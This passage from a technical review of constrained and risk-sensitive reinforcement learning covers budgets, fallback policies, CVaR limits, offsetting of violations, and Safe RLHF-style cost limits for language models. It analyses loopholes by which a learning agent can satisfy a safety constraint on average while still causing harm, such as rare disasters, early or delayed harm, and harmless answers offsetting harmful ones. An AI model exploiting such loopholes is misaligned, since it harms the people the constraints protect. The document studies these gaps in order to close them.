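Ending an episode when it exceeds the budget removes the first gap only if the termination reward is low enough. Sun and colleagues prove that such a reward exists when the environment is deterministic. If the best compliant policy earns 10 and another policy earns 50 before it exceeds the budget, the termination reward must be below −40. When outcomes involve chance, the reward may need to be far lower. A policy that earns 1 more than the best compliant one, but exceeds the budget in one episode out of 1,000, still has the higher average reward unless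 the termination penalty is about 1,000. As the chance of exceeding the budget shrinks, the required penalty grows without limit.

Termination can even benefit the agent. One of their tasks is a maze with lava, where each step away from the goal has a reward of −0.1 and an episode lasts 32 steps. If termination had a reward of 0, an agent that could not find the goal would do best to step into the lava immediately, because it would avoid losing up to about 3 points.

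The method of Chen and colleagues also ends the episode when the budget runs out, without any extra penalty. In one of their examples, the budget is 0.5, and a safe action always has a cost of 0.5 and a reward of 0.5. A risky action has a cost of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a reward of 0.8 if the agent is still within budget. The risky action meets a limit of 0.5 on the expected cost, but its average reward is only 0.4 when exceeding the budget ends the episode, so the agent chooses the safe action.

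That result depends on the size of the rewards. If the risky action led to a reward of 1.2, it would earn 0.6 on average, and the best policy would exceed the budget in half of all episodes. This is harmless when the budget is a battery's charge, because a robot can't use energy it doesn't have, but when the budget limits injuries, the episode ends only after the excess injuries have happened.

Sun and colleagues provide little evidence about budgets above zero. In most of their experiments on budget tasks, they set the budget to 0, so any cost ended the episode. In a car navigation task, this led to lower costs and higher rewards than tracking a positive budget. That suggests the zero budget was easier to learn from, since a perfectly trained agent would get at least as much reward with a larger budget.

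### Switching to a safe policy

In the real world, ending an episode may not be safe either. A drone that stops its motors in mid-air will crash. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, instead switch to a cautious fallback policy before the budget runs out. They obtain this policy in advance from a simulator or recorded data. Their method, SOOPER, lets the agent take an action a in state s only if:

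(discounted cost so far) + γᵗ × Q(s, a) < d

Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action a in state s and then following the fallback policy, with a penalty added wherever the method's model of the environment is uncertain. If the action fails the test, the fallback policy takes over for the rest of the episode.

SOOPER also removes the need to choose a penalty. The agent trains in a learned simulation that ends whenever the fallback policy would take over. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback policy would go on to earn. It therefore avoids triggering the fallback when it can safely earn more by itself, and it has no incentive to exceed the limit because the test stops it first.

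This closes both gaps left by a finite penalty, provided the fallback policy is as safe as the method assumes. The other loopholes remain. The agent can use up everything above the fallback policy's reserve in its first few steps, and the next episode starts with a full budget.

The guarantee is also weaker than an almost-sure limit. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within d in every training episode, but the actual cost of an episode can be higher. Suppose the limit is 25, the agent has accumulated a cost of 20 and, ignoring discounting, the fallback policy would add 4.9 on average. If the fallback policy adds 49 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, some of these episodes will reach a total cost of 69. To prevent this, the test would have to use the fallback policy's worst-case cost, as the recursion of Castellano and colleagues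 does for the safest available action.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER in five simulated tasks where the fallback policy had been trained under slightly different physics, and it met the limit throughout training in all five. They also trained a small remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car eventually earned about twice as much reward as the fallback policy, while its measured cost stayed within the limit. These costs are averages over episodes or runs, so they support the guarantee the paper proves but do not show how often a single episode exceeded the limit.

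## Limits on the worst share of episodes

A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR) constrains the mean total cost of the worst share q of episodes. It falls between a limit on the mean and a budget for every episode. When q = 100%, CVaR is the ordinary mean. As q shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the cost of the worst possible episode, and the limit becomes an almost-sure budget.

A related measure, value at risk, is the smallest total that at most a share q of episodes exceed. It marks where the worst share begins, and CVaR is the average total within that share. The table gives both for the four schedules.

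| Schedule | Mean | Value at risk, q = 5% | CVaR, q = 5% | CVaR, q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, Early, Late | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Rare | 25 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |

Under Rare, 2.5% of episodes cost 1,000. Half of the worst 5% therefore cost 1,000 and the other half cost nothing, for a mean of 500. The value at risk is 0 because fewer than 5% of episodes cost anything.

Algorithms usually calculate CVaR with a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000, where C is the total cost of an episode:

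CVaR_q(C) = min over z of { z + E[max(0, C − z)] / q }

The number z is a trial threshold, and the expectation is the average amount by which episodes exceed it. For Rare with q = 5%, any z from 0 to 1,000 gives z + 0.025 × (1,000 − z)/0.05 = 500 + 0.5z. The smallest value is 500, at z = 0, and this z is also the value at risk.

The meaning of α varies between papers. Samuelson and Yang (2018), in *Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, write α for 1 − q, so the worst 10% is α = 0.9. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, write α for q, so the worst 10% is α = 0.1.

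### One disaster in 800 episodes

Suppose an agent's episodes cost 1,000 with probability p and nothing otherwise. If p is at most 5%, the CVaR at q = 5% is 1,000p/0.05. A limit of 25 therefore allows:

p = 25 × 0.05/1,000 = 0.00125, or one episode in 800

A limit of 25 on the mean allows one episode in 40 to have a cost of 1,000. The same limit on CVaR, the mean of the worst 5% of episodes, allows one in 800, so it is 20 times as strict about disasters of this size. It still permits them because clean episodes within the worst 5% can offset a disaster. The worst 5% of 800 episodes is 40 episodes, one with a cost of 1,000 and 39 with no cost, which is the same mixture as Rare.

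The other 760 episodes must also have zero cost, since any episode with a cost would replace a zero-cost one in the worst 5%. If ordinary episodes each have a cost of 20, the limit allows a disaster only about once in 3,900 episodes.

A CVaR limit also prevents frequent small overruns. If at least 5% of episodes exceeded 25, the mean of the worst 5% would exceed 25 too. A limit of 25 on the mean of all episodes would allow about 96% of them to exceed 25 slightly.

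The stricter CVaR limit can change which policy is best. In the earlier example, under a limit on the mean, mixing cautious and reckless episodes earned 20 and the moderate policy earned 19. Under the CVaR limit, the agent can be reckless in only one episode out of 80, so the mixture earns 10.5 and the moderate policy, which still earns 19, is better.

A limit on CVaR also favours steady behaviour, but the agent needs memory to behave steadily. In the example of Castellano and colleagues, where each move left brings one unit of reward and one of damage, an agent that counts five moves left and then goes right has a CVaR of 5 at every q. An agent that goes left with a fixed probability of 5/6 has the same mean damage but a CVaR of about 21 at q = 5%. To bring that down to 5, the second agent would have to lower the probability to about 0.48, and its average reward would fall from 5 to about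 0.9.

### Investors who leave the worst cases uninsured

A limit of 25 on the value at risk is much weaker, because it only requires that at most 5% of episodes have a cost above 25. An agent could incur a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of 20, twice as often as under Rare.

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, showed that a rational investor takes advantage of this. Their investor maximises the expected utility of final wealth, but must keep the chance of ending below a floor under a limit. In one illustration, the investor starts with wealth of 1, the floor is 0.9 and the limit is 1%.

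The investor can in effect buy insurance against each state of the market separately, and insurance costs most for the worst states. The cheapest way to comply with the limit is to insure against moderately bad states and leave the worst 1% uninsured. Paying for the insurance leaves less wealth in the uninsured states, so large losses are larger than they would have been without the limit.

Basak and Shapiro then replaced the limit with one on the expected size of the shortfall below the floor, weighted by market prices. The investor now kept more wealth in the worst states than an unconstrained investor would. Like CVaR, this limit depends on how large the losses are, but it fixes a floor instead of a share of outcomes. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) found that the effect of the original limit is milder when prices can jump suddenly.

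In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) give the agent its cost so far as an input and penalise episodes whose cost exceeds a threshold. They prove that a fixed penalty for each such episode corresponds to a limit on the probability of exceeding the threshold, as in a value-at-risk constraint. A penalty proportional to the overrun corresponds to a limit on the expected overrun.

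The second kind of limit also bounds CVaR. By the formula above, if the expected overrun beyond z is at most β, the CVaR is at most z + β/q. For example, at q = 5%, a threshold of 20 and an expected overrun of at most 0.25 guarantee a CVaR of at most 25.

### The timing of harm within an episode

CVaR changes only how a constraint combines episodes, so the CVaR of the total cost cannot reflect anything about an episode that the total leaves out. Every episode under Spread, Early and Late has a total cost of 25, so all three schedules have a CVaR of 25 at every q, although the motor in the earlier example survives only Spread.

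If the total discounts later costs, an agent can also still pass at every q by delaying its harm.

### A plan that fails when judged midway

The same plan can also meet a CVaR limit at one time and break it at another. Suppose a delivery robot meets a storm in one episode out of 100. If it keeps going, it has a 50% chance of an accident with a cost of 200. If it takes shelter, the cost is always 20 and it earns less reward. Episodes without a storm have zero cost, and the limit on the CVaR is 25 at q = 5%.

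At the start of an episode, the policy of pressing on has a 0.5% chance of leading to an accident, so its CVaR is 200 × 0.005/0.05 = 20. Once the storm has begun, the worst 5% of outcomes are all accidents.

| Plan for a storm | CVaR at the start | CVaR once the storm has begun |
|---|---|---|
| Press on | 20 | 200 |
| Take shelter | 4 | 20 |

Planning to press on through a storm earns more reward than planning to shelter, and it meets the limit at the start because storms are rare, so it is the best plan. Once a storm arrives, the same limit rules out pressing on and requires shelter. Similarly, in an example from Chong and colleagues, a lottery winner could squander money because winning was unlikely.

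This property is called time inconsistency. *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea, 2022) gives an example with two decisions and costs that can be negative. At the start, the best plan has a CVaR of −0.7 over the worst 10% of outcomes, and the runner-up has a CVaR of 0. But in one state the agent may reach along the way, the planned action has a CVaR of 2 and the alternative has 0.

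The disagreement can also go the other way. Suppose an episode takes route A or route B with equal probability. Route A always has a cost of 25, while route B has a cost of 500 in one episode out of 400 and zero otherwise. Each route has a CVaR of 25 at q = 5%. Across both routes, the worst 5% of episodes includes every episode with a cost of 500, and the rest are from route A, so the mean cost is about 36.9. The agent breaks the limit at the start of the episode, although it meets the limit once it is on either route.

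Samuelson and Yang describe two replies. The agent can precommit, choosing the best plan at the start and sticking to it, or it can use a risk measure that takes account of later judgements. Precommitment is reasonable if the designer cares only about how often accidents happen across a fleet, but it is harder to defend to someone standing next to the robot in the storm, who faces a 50% chance of an accident.

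### Nested CVaR

The usual measure of the second kind is nested, or dynamic, CVaR. It starts at the last step and works backwards:

Vₜ = CVaR_q(cₜ + Vₜ₊₁)

Here Vₜ is the risk from step t onwards, and each CVaR covers only what can happen at that step. In the storm, V is 200 for pressing on and 20 for taking shelter. At the start, these become 200 × 0.01/0.05 = 40 and 20 × 0.01/0.05 = 4, so a limit of 25 now rules out pressing on.

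Nested CVaR is time-consistent, meaning that if two plans have the same costs up to some step, and one is at least as good from every state the agent might then be in, that plan is also at least as good at the start. But a limit applied only at the start is still not enough. If storms came only once in 1,000 episodes, pressing on would have a nested CVaR of 4 at the start but 200 in the storm. To prevent this, the designer has to apply the limit in every state the agent might reach.

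Nested CVaR is often far more cautious than ordinary CVaR, because it assumes bad luck at every step. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) illustrates this with two random moves and four equally likely endings, the worst two of which cost 2 and 4. With q = 50%, the ordinary CVaR is 3. The nested CVaR is 4, because the worst half of the first move followed by the worst half of the second always leads to the worst ending.

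The gap grows with the number of steps. Suppose an agent has an independent 2.5% chance of causing one unit of harm at each of 1,000 steps. Its mean cost is 25, and its CVaR at q = 5% is only about 36 because good and bad luck largely cancel out within an episode. Its nested CVaR is 0.5 per step, or 500 in total. Rare also has a nested CVaR of 500 if the coin flip happens at the start, so nested CVaR does not distinguish mild, scattered harm from rare disasters. To meet a nested limit of 25, the first agent would have to cut its mean cost to 1.25.

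But nested CVaR can also be less strict than ordinary CVaR. In the two-route example, both routes have a CVaR of 25 when the agent sets out on them, so the nested CVaR is 25, while the ordinary CVaR is 36.9.

### Why a common way to calculate CVaR fails

Ordinary CVaR avoids this excess caution, but it is harder to optimise. The agent can track its running total, as it does with a budget, but that total can take any value in a large range. In 2015 Chow and colleagues proposed tracking a risk level instead, a number between 0 and 1 that sets what share of the remaining outcomes to consider, starting from the worst. Many later methods built on this idea, known as the dual decomposition. In 2023 Hau and colleagues found a small example in which the decomposition selects the wrong policy.

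*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) explains the failure with an example in which the agent wants to maximise the mean reward of the worst half of runs. The first move leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and only state 1 offers a choice. The method's policy takes action 2 in state 1 when the risk level is at most 0.5, and action 1 when it is higher.

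The method leaves the risk level at 0.5 after the first move, so the agent takes action 2. The worst half of runs are then exactly those that pass through state 1. Evaluating them correctly requires a risk level of 1 in state 1, so that every outcome there counts, but at that level the policy prescribes action 1, which the agent does not take. No risk level fits both the policy's behaviour and its true worst runs, so the method overestimates the reward in those runs.

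Godbout and Durand prove that any error of this kind is an overestimate. If cost replaced reward, the same error would understate the cost of the worst episodes, and a policy could appear to meet a limit that it breaks. The method correctly evaluates policies whose actions don't depend on the risk level.

The method was also supposed to give a single policy for every q, but they show that this is impossible in general. In the same example, the best action in state 1 differs for the worst 25%, 50% and 75% of runs, although the risk level there is 0.5 in all three cases. They recommend training a separate policy for each q that matters.

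### Training agents on their worst episodes

Deep learning methods usually estimate the distribution of future cost directly. An early example is worst-case soft actor critic (*WCSAC*; Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021), which adds a safety critic to the standard algorithm SAC. The safety critic is a neural network that estimates how future cost varies as well as its mean. WCSAC calculates the CVaR from this estimate and adjusts the penalty for cost accordingly. Yang and colleagues report that WCSAC controls risk better than methods that limit the mean.

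*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that WCSAC's penalty depends on the critic's own estimate, so if the critic underestimates the worst costs early in training, the penalty stays too small to prevent violations. The critic has few examples of these costs to learn from, because a nearly safe policy rarely produces costly episodes.

Tetteh and Fleming measured how well standard algorithms limit cost in their worst episodes. They trained policies on Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five methods that limit the mean cost to 25, then ran each final policy for 100 new episodes and averaged the costs of the ten most costly. The table gives the results for PointGoal1, where a simple robot has to reach a series of goals among hazards. Each row averages three or four training runs.

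| Method | Reward | Mean cost | Mean cost of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |

In two harder tasks, the worst tenth of episodes had an average cost between 246 and 455, up to 18 times the limit. Most of these policies also had a mean cost above the limit, so their bad episodes partly reflect poor training. CPO is the clearest example of a policy that meets the limit on average but has a bad tail, with a mean cost of 19 overall and 139 in its worst tenth of episodes.

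Stricter constraints did not solve the problem in these navigation tasks. Tetteh and Fleming tried several methods, including penalties based on the worst tenth of recent episodes, critics that estimate CVaR, and Sauté RL-style budgets. As the penalties grew, the reward fell towards zero, but the worst tenth of episodes in PointGoal1 still had a cost above about 130. A robot that hardly moved should be able to avoid most hazards there, so the failure is probably partly due to the training methods. Each setting had only one training run.

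Results were much better for simulated running robots with a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming's OQ-SAC, which penalises an estimate of the CVaR, kept the worst tenth of episodes within the limit of 25 in every training run for three of four robots, and in four of five runs for the fourth. WCSAC managed this for two of the four. But a version of OQ-SAC that penalised the mean also met the limit in every run for the two robots on which Tetteh and Fleming tested it.

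An agent may be able to control its worst episodes when it can often be safe and earn a high reward in the same episode. The running robots can do both by going slightly slower, but in one navigation task, only 7% of OQ-SAC's test episodes were safe with a high reward. This evidence is suggestive at best. At least one method succeeded in every running task, and none succeeded in any navigation task, so another difference between the two kinds of task could explain the results.

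Testing for rare disasters also takes many episodes. An agent that averages one disaster per 800 episodes has an 88% chance of completing a 100-episode test without one. The test would need about 2,400 episodes to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

### Worst steps instead of worst episodes

CVaR can also apply to single steps. In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) do this with optimised certainty equivalents, a family of risk measures that includes CVaR. These have the same form as the formula above, but can replace max(0, C − z)/q with other functions of the overrun. Their constraint limits the risk of a reading at a step chosen at random from all episodes, with less weight on later steps.

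Pooling the steps discards which episode each one came from. Ignoring discounting, 2.5% of steps are harmful under all four schedules, so the mean cost of the worst 5% of steps is 0.5 for each schedule, including Rare. When every cost is 0 or 1 and harmful steps make up less than a share q of all steps, this CVaR equals the mean cost per step divided by q, so constraining it only sets a stricter limit on the mean.

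A per-step CVaR is more useful when readings vary in size. A robot that always moves at 1 m/s has the same mean speed as one that stands still for 95% of steps and moves at 20 m/s for the other 5%. At q = 5%, the CVaR of speed is 1 m/s for the first robot and 20 m/s for the second.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on four Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks with random noise added to the robot's actions. They compared it with PPO, which ignores costs, and trained for 5 to 10 million steps. The figures are means over the last ten episodes.

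| Task | PPO: cost | PPO: reward | Per-step CVaR: cost | Per-step CVaR: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 24.29 | 0 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 60.18 | 0 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 21.89 | 0 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0.93 | 0 | 2.42 |

The constrained agent incurred no cost in any task, though in Button it gave up about nine tenths of the reward. The measured quantity in these tasks was 0 or 1, so a strict enough limit on its mean might have worked as well, and the comparison with an unconstrained agent does not rule that out.

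The Goal result looks much better than Tetteh and Fleming's results in the same task, where none of their policies kept its worst tenth of episodes within 25. Longer training may explain part of the difference, since they trained for only 1 million steps. But a policy that fails in as many as about 26% of episodes could plausibly produce ten clean ones, so ten episodes are far too few to show that the worst tenth is safe.

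## Offsetting harm with good behaviour

A limit on a mean lets clean episodes pay for harmful ones, and a CVaR limit allows the same within the worst share. Offsetting can also happen between the steps of one episode, between the episodes of a training run, and between the people who use a language model. In all these cases it depends on where the constraint applies one operation, the positive part:

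[x]₊ = max(0, x)

Let x₁ to xₙ be the amounts by which n readings exceed a limit, with negative numbers for readings below it. A constraint can add the amounts and then take the positive part, or take the positive part of each amount and then add:

[x₁ + … + xₙ]₊ ≤ [x₁]₊ + … + [xₙ]₊

Readings below the limit cancel readings above it on the left side but count as zero on the right. If the overruns add up to P and the shortfalls to N, the left side is max(0, P − N) and the right side is P. The difference, which is the smaller of P and N, is the amount of harm that cancellation hides.

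### Between the steps of an episode

Signed costs often arise because a designer subtracts a limit from a reading. Suppose a car has a speed limit of 20 m/s and its cost at each step is its speed minus 20. It drives at 18 m/s for 90 steps and at 38 m/s for 10 steps. The slow steps add up to −180 and the fast ones to +180, so the car satisfies a limit of zero on its total cost, which limits only its average speed. If negative costs are set to zero before adding, the total violation is 180.

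*A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (Germano, Stradi and colleagues, 2024) uses costs that can offset one another. Each step has a cost between −1 and 1, where zero or less means compliance. The costs are summed over steps and then over episodes, without setting negative values to zero, so one hundred steps at −0.1 offset ten steps at 1. This suits one of the paper's examples, bidding for advertisements on a fixed budget, because low spending in one hour makes up for high spending in another. It is unsuitable for another example, self-driving cars that must avoid crashes, because safe driving at other times does not make up for a crash.

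*Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a related problem called offsetting. It can arise when a penalty compares the actual state of the world with the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing. In one example, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, where it would otherwise break. The intact vase is now a penalized difference between the two states. After collecting the reward, the agent can remove the difference by putting the vase back on the belt, where it breaks.

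Compared with doing nothing from the start, rescuing the vase counts as −1 unit of harm and breaking it afterwards counts as +1, so the total is zero. The proposed remedy is to compare each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Putting the vase back then counts as +1, because the vase would have stayed safe if the agent had done nothing at that point. But some offsetting is desirable. An agent that props open a fire door is penalised for opening it and again for closing it later, because closing it is also a departure from doing nothing. The penalty therefore discourages the agent from tidying up after itself.

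### Between training episodes

An agent that is still learning changes its policy from one episode to the next. Let Jₖ be the expected total cost of the policy it uses in episode k, and d the cost limit. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, define the violation over K episodes in two ways:

signed violation: (J₁ − d) + (J₂ − d) + … + (J_K − d)

cancellation-free violation: [J₁ − d]₊ + [J₂ − d]₊ + … + [J_K − d]₊

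An upper bound on the cancellation-free violation is also an upper bound on the signed violation, but the reverse is not true. Other papers call the signed violation weak, soft or cumulative, and the cancellation-free violation strong or hard.

The term "zero constraint violation" can mislead. In *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs*, Zhou, Wei and Ying (2024) prove it for their algorithm over the whole of training, but they measure the signed sum of violations across episodes, so an algorithm can achieve zero and still break the limit in many episodes.

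The Lagrangian method can produce this pattern. In the earlier example, a cautious policy earns a reward of 10 with a cost of 0, a reckless one earns 50 with a cost of 100, and the cost limit is 25. Suppose the agent picks the policy with the higher reward minus λ times cost, where λ is the multiplier. After each choice, λ rises by 0.001 for each unit of cost above the limit or falls by 0.001 for each unit below it. If λ starts at 0.39, training goes as follows.

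| Episode | λ | Score of reckless policy | Score of cautious policy | Agent's choice | Cost minus limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.390 | 11 | 10 | reckless | +75 |
| 2 | 0.465 | 3.5 | 10 | cautious | −25 |
| 3 | 0.440 | 6 | 10 | cautious | −25 |
| 4 | 0.415 | 8.5 | 10 | cautious | −25 |
| 5 | 0.390 | 11 | 10 | reckless | +75 |

The cycle repeats every four episodes. Its signed violations sum to 75 − 3 × 25 = 0, and its average reward is 20, the same as for the best mixture of the two policies. Updating λ in smaller steps doesn't help, because a reckless episode still raises λ three times as much as a cautious episode lowers it, so the agent is still reckless a quarter of the time.

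Stopping the training doesn't produce a good policy either, because the latest policy is at four times the limit or so cautious that it earns half of what it could. Zhou and colleagues note that with earlier methods of this type, a designer who wants a near-optimal policy has to store all the policies from training and pick one at random for each episode.

Neural networks change more gradually than this, so the swings in real training are less abrupt. Researchers have also damped the swings with steadier updates to the multiplier, such as the PID-Lagrangian method in the Sauté RL comparison. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) describes that approach as successful in experiments but without guarantees.

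### What a cancellation-free measure still averages

The cancellation-free violation takes the positive part of each policy's expected cost, not of an episode's actual cost. The table compares the alternating agent with two others over 1,000 episodes. One flips a weighted coin at the start of each episode and is reckless with probability 1/4. The other follows the moderate policy from the same example, which always incurs a cost of 25.

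| Agent | Signed violation | Cancellation-free violation | Actual overruns, added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 0 | 18,750 | 18,750 |
| Coin flip | 0 | 0 | 18,750 on average |
| Moderate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coin-flipping agent causes as much harm as the alternating one, and in equally large amounts, but it has no cancellation-free violation because its policy has an expected cost of exactly 25 in every episode. Ruling out cancellation between policies therefore does not exclude Rare, whose clean and harmful episodes come from a single policy. Excluding Rare requires taking the positive part one stage earlier, of each episode's actual cost.

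The cancellation-free measure is still useful because it shows whether the agent keeps returning to policies that break the limit. That matters to anyone who might stop training at an arbitrary moment and deploy the resulting policy.

### Algorithms that rule out cancellation

Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms for environments with a limited number of states. Two of them solve a linear program before each episode to find the best policy that could plausibly meet the limit. Their cancellation-free violation grows roughly with √K. For the other two, which use Lagrange multipliers, Efroni and colleagues could prove such a bound only for the signed violation. They attributed this to the method rather than to a weakness in their proof, and left open whether a Lagrangian algorithm could do better.

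The question matters because linear programs become very large. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps per episode, the more accurate of the two programs has roughly a billion variables. Lagrangian methods replace this program with ordinary planning problems, which are much easier to solve.

Müller and colleagues gave a partial answer in 2023. Their algorithm, OptAug-CMDP, uses an augmented Lagrangian, in which the price of cost rises with the policy's own expected cost. Written for a reward R and a single constraint, each policy maximises:

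R − [λ + η(J − d)]₊² / (2η)

The new multiplier is then the expression inside the brackets. In the two-policy example, let p be the probability of recklessness, so that R = 10 + 40p and J = 100p. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.39, the best choice is p = 0.35, which raises the multiplier to 0.4. After that, the best choice is p = 0.25, which gives an expected cost of 25 and keeps the multiplier at 0.4. The ordinary method never settles because, at any λ other than 0.4, either p = 0 or p = 1 scores higher than every mixture.

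For an unknown environment, Müller and colleagues prove that the cancellation-free violation and the loss of reward both grow roughly with √K, where K is the number of episodes. Suppose the bound on the violation is 10√K. Over 10,000 episodes the total is at most 1,000, so at most 200 episodes, or 2%, can use a policy that exceeds the limit by 5 or more. Over a million episodes the share falls to 0.2%. A bound on the signed violation does not cap this share, since an agent could exceed the limit by 5 in half of its episodes forever if it stayed 5 below the limit in the rest.

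The guarantee holds only if the designer supplies a policy that is known to stay below the limit and knows a lower bound on its margin. The algorithm first runs this policy to learn about the environment, and halving the margin can quadruple the number of these episodes needed. Computation also becomes heavy. With the settings in the proof, the bound on the number of planning problems per update grows with the fifth power of the episode number, so it is 32 times as high at episode 2,000 of the main phase as at episode 1,000. The guarantee still allows some episodes to break the limit, although Müller and colleagues describe the algorithm as provably safe while exploring.

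Other algorithms keep the expected cost within the limit in every training episode, with high probability. DOPE+, from *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024), does this by adding a margin to the estimated cost of each action to cover uncertainty about both the cost and what happens next. A policy that meets the limit with these inflated costs also meets it with the true ones.

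Early in training the margins can be so large that no policy passes, so DOPE+ also needs a known safe policy to fall back on. The bound on lost reward is proportional to √K divided by the gap between the limit and the safe policy's expected cost. With a limit of 25, a safe policy with an expected cost of 24 gives a bound five times as large as one with an expected cost of 20.

Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, extended such guarantees to environments with very many states. They assume a linear CMDP, in which a fixed number of known features describes rewards, costs and transitions, so the computation depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. Their algorithm uses the safe policy only while its estimate of that policy's safety is still uncertain. For a simplified problem with one step per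 episode, they prove that the number of these uses grows only logarithmically with K.

Kitamura and colleagues' bound on the loss of reward again grows with √K. It also grows with the fourth power of the episode's length, so doubling the number of steps multiplies it by 16. Actual losses may be much smaller. The theory covers only a single constraint.

To explain why they limit whole episodes instead of single steps, Kitamura and colleagues give the example of a drone that can tolerate a brief surge in energy use but not an empty battery. However, their constraint would not protect the battery, because it limits only the expected energy use of each flight, and protecting the battery requires an almost-sure budget.

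In more recent work, researchers often assess only whether the final policy is good. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes guarantees about the final policy from guarantees about all of training. A guarantee about the final policy is enough if training takes place in a simulator, where violations hurt nobody, but not if a robot learns among people.

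### Between prompts to a language model

Offsetting works differently in language models, where each prompt and its answer can count as one short episode. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions become the reward.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Safe RLHF*, split this feedback in two. A reward model scores how helpful an answer is, and a cost model scores how harmful it is, with positive costs for harmful answers and negative costs for harmless ones. They said they wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Because this is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, they instead used a Lagrange multiplier to limit the mean cost over all prompts and answers.

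Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the loophole in limiting only the mean cost "safety compensation". If one answer has a cost of −10 and another 5, the mean is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is harmful. If the model gave only these two kinds of answer, up to two thirds could be harmful without the mean rising above zero.

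In *Safe RLHF*, a cost is in effect the logarithm of the odds that the answer is harmful. A cost of 5 means a probability of about 99.3%, and a cost of −10 means about one in 22,000. Negative costs therefore don't represent harm that the model has prevented. Lowering the cost of a harmless answer from −5 to −10 only makes the cost model more confident that the answer is harmless, but the lower cost still offsets harmful answers elsewhere.

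Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, counts any answer's negative cost as zero before averaging. In every training batch, it trains on harmless answers only to make them more helpful, and on harmful ones with a penalty for their cost. The penalty rises with the average cost calculated this way, up to a ceiling, and never falls. One experiment started with a model that met the limit on mean cost even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with that limit did not make the model safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

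They also compared RePO with *Safe RLHF* on two small models. They used the cost model to evaluate answers to one set of prompts and OpenAI's GPT-4 to evaluate answers to another.

| Model | Training | Change in helpfulness score | Mean cost | Safe answers (cost model) | Safe answers (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | before safety training | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | *Safe RLHF* | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
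| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | before safety training | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | *Safe RLHF* | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

In the *Safe RLHF* version of Llama, safe answers offset unsafe ones. Its mean cost is almost 7 below the limit, yet the same cost model classifies 23% of its answers as unsafe. RePO lowers this share to 8.5% and slightly improves helpfulness.

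Peng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the positive part, but other differences may have contributed. RePO's penalty cannot fall during training, whereas a Lagrange multiplier can. RePO also reached a much lower mean cost on Llama, so it may have weighted safety more heavily overall. The Alpaca comparison used a *Safe RLHF* model that its developers had already released, not one trained under the same conditions. RePO did not achieve its goal of making every answer safe, since GPT-4 still judged 28% and 31% of the answers unsafe.

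Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also use a positive part, but they take it after averaging. Their method applies a fixed penalty only when the mean cost exceeds the limit, so a harmful answer gets no correction if the mean complies. They acknowledge that this enforces safety only in expectation, but argue that a limit on every answer would make training brittle because the worst possible answer would dominate training. This objection is fair against a strict limit on the maximum, but it does not apply to RePO, which averages the positive parts.

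Their cost model does restrict compensation in another way, by scoring every answer between 0 and 1. A harmless answer can therefore offset only a little harm. With a limit of 0.1 on the mean, it takes nine answers that score 0 to offset one that scores 1, so at most 10% of answers can have the worst score, compared with two thirds in the example above.

### High confidence in a mean

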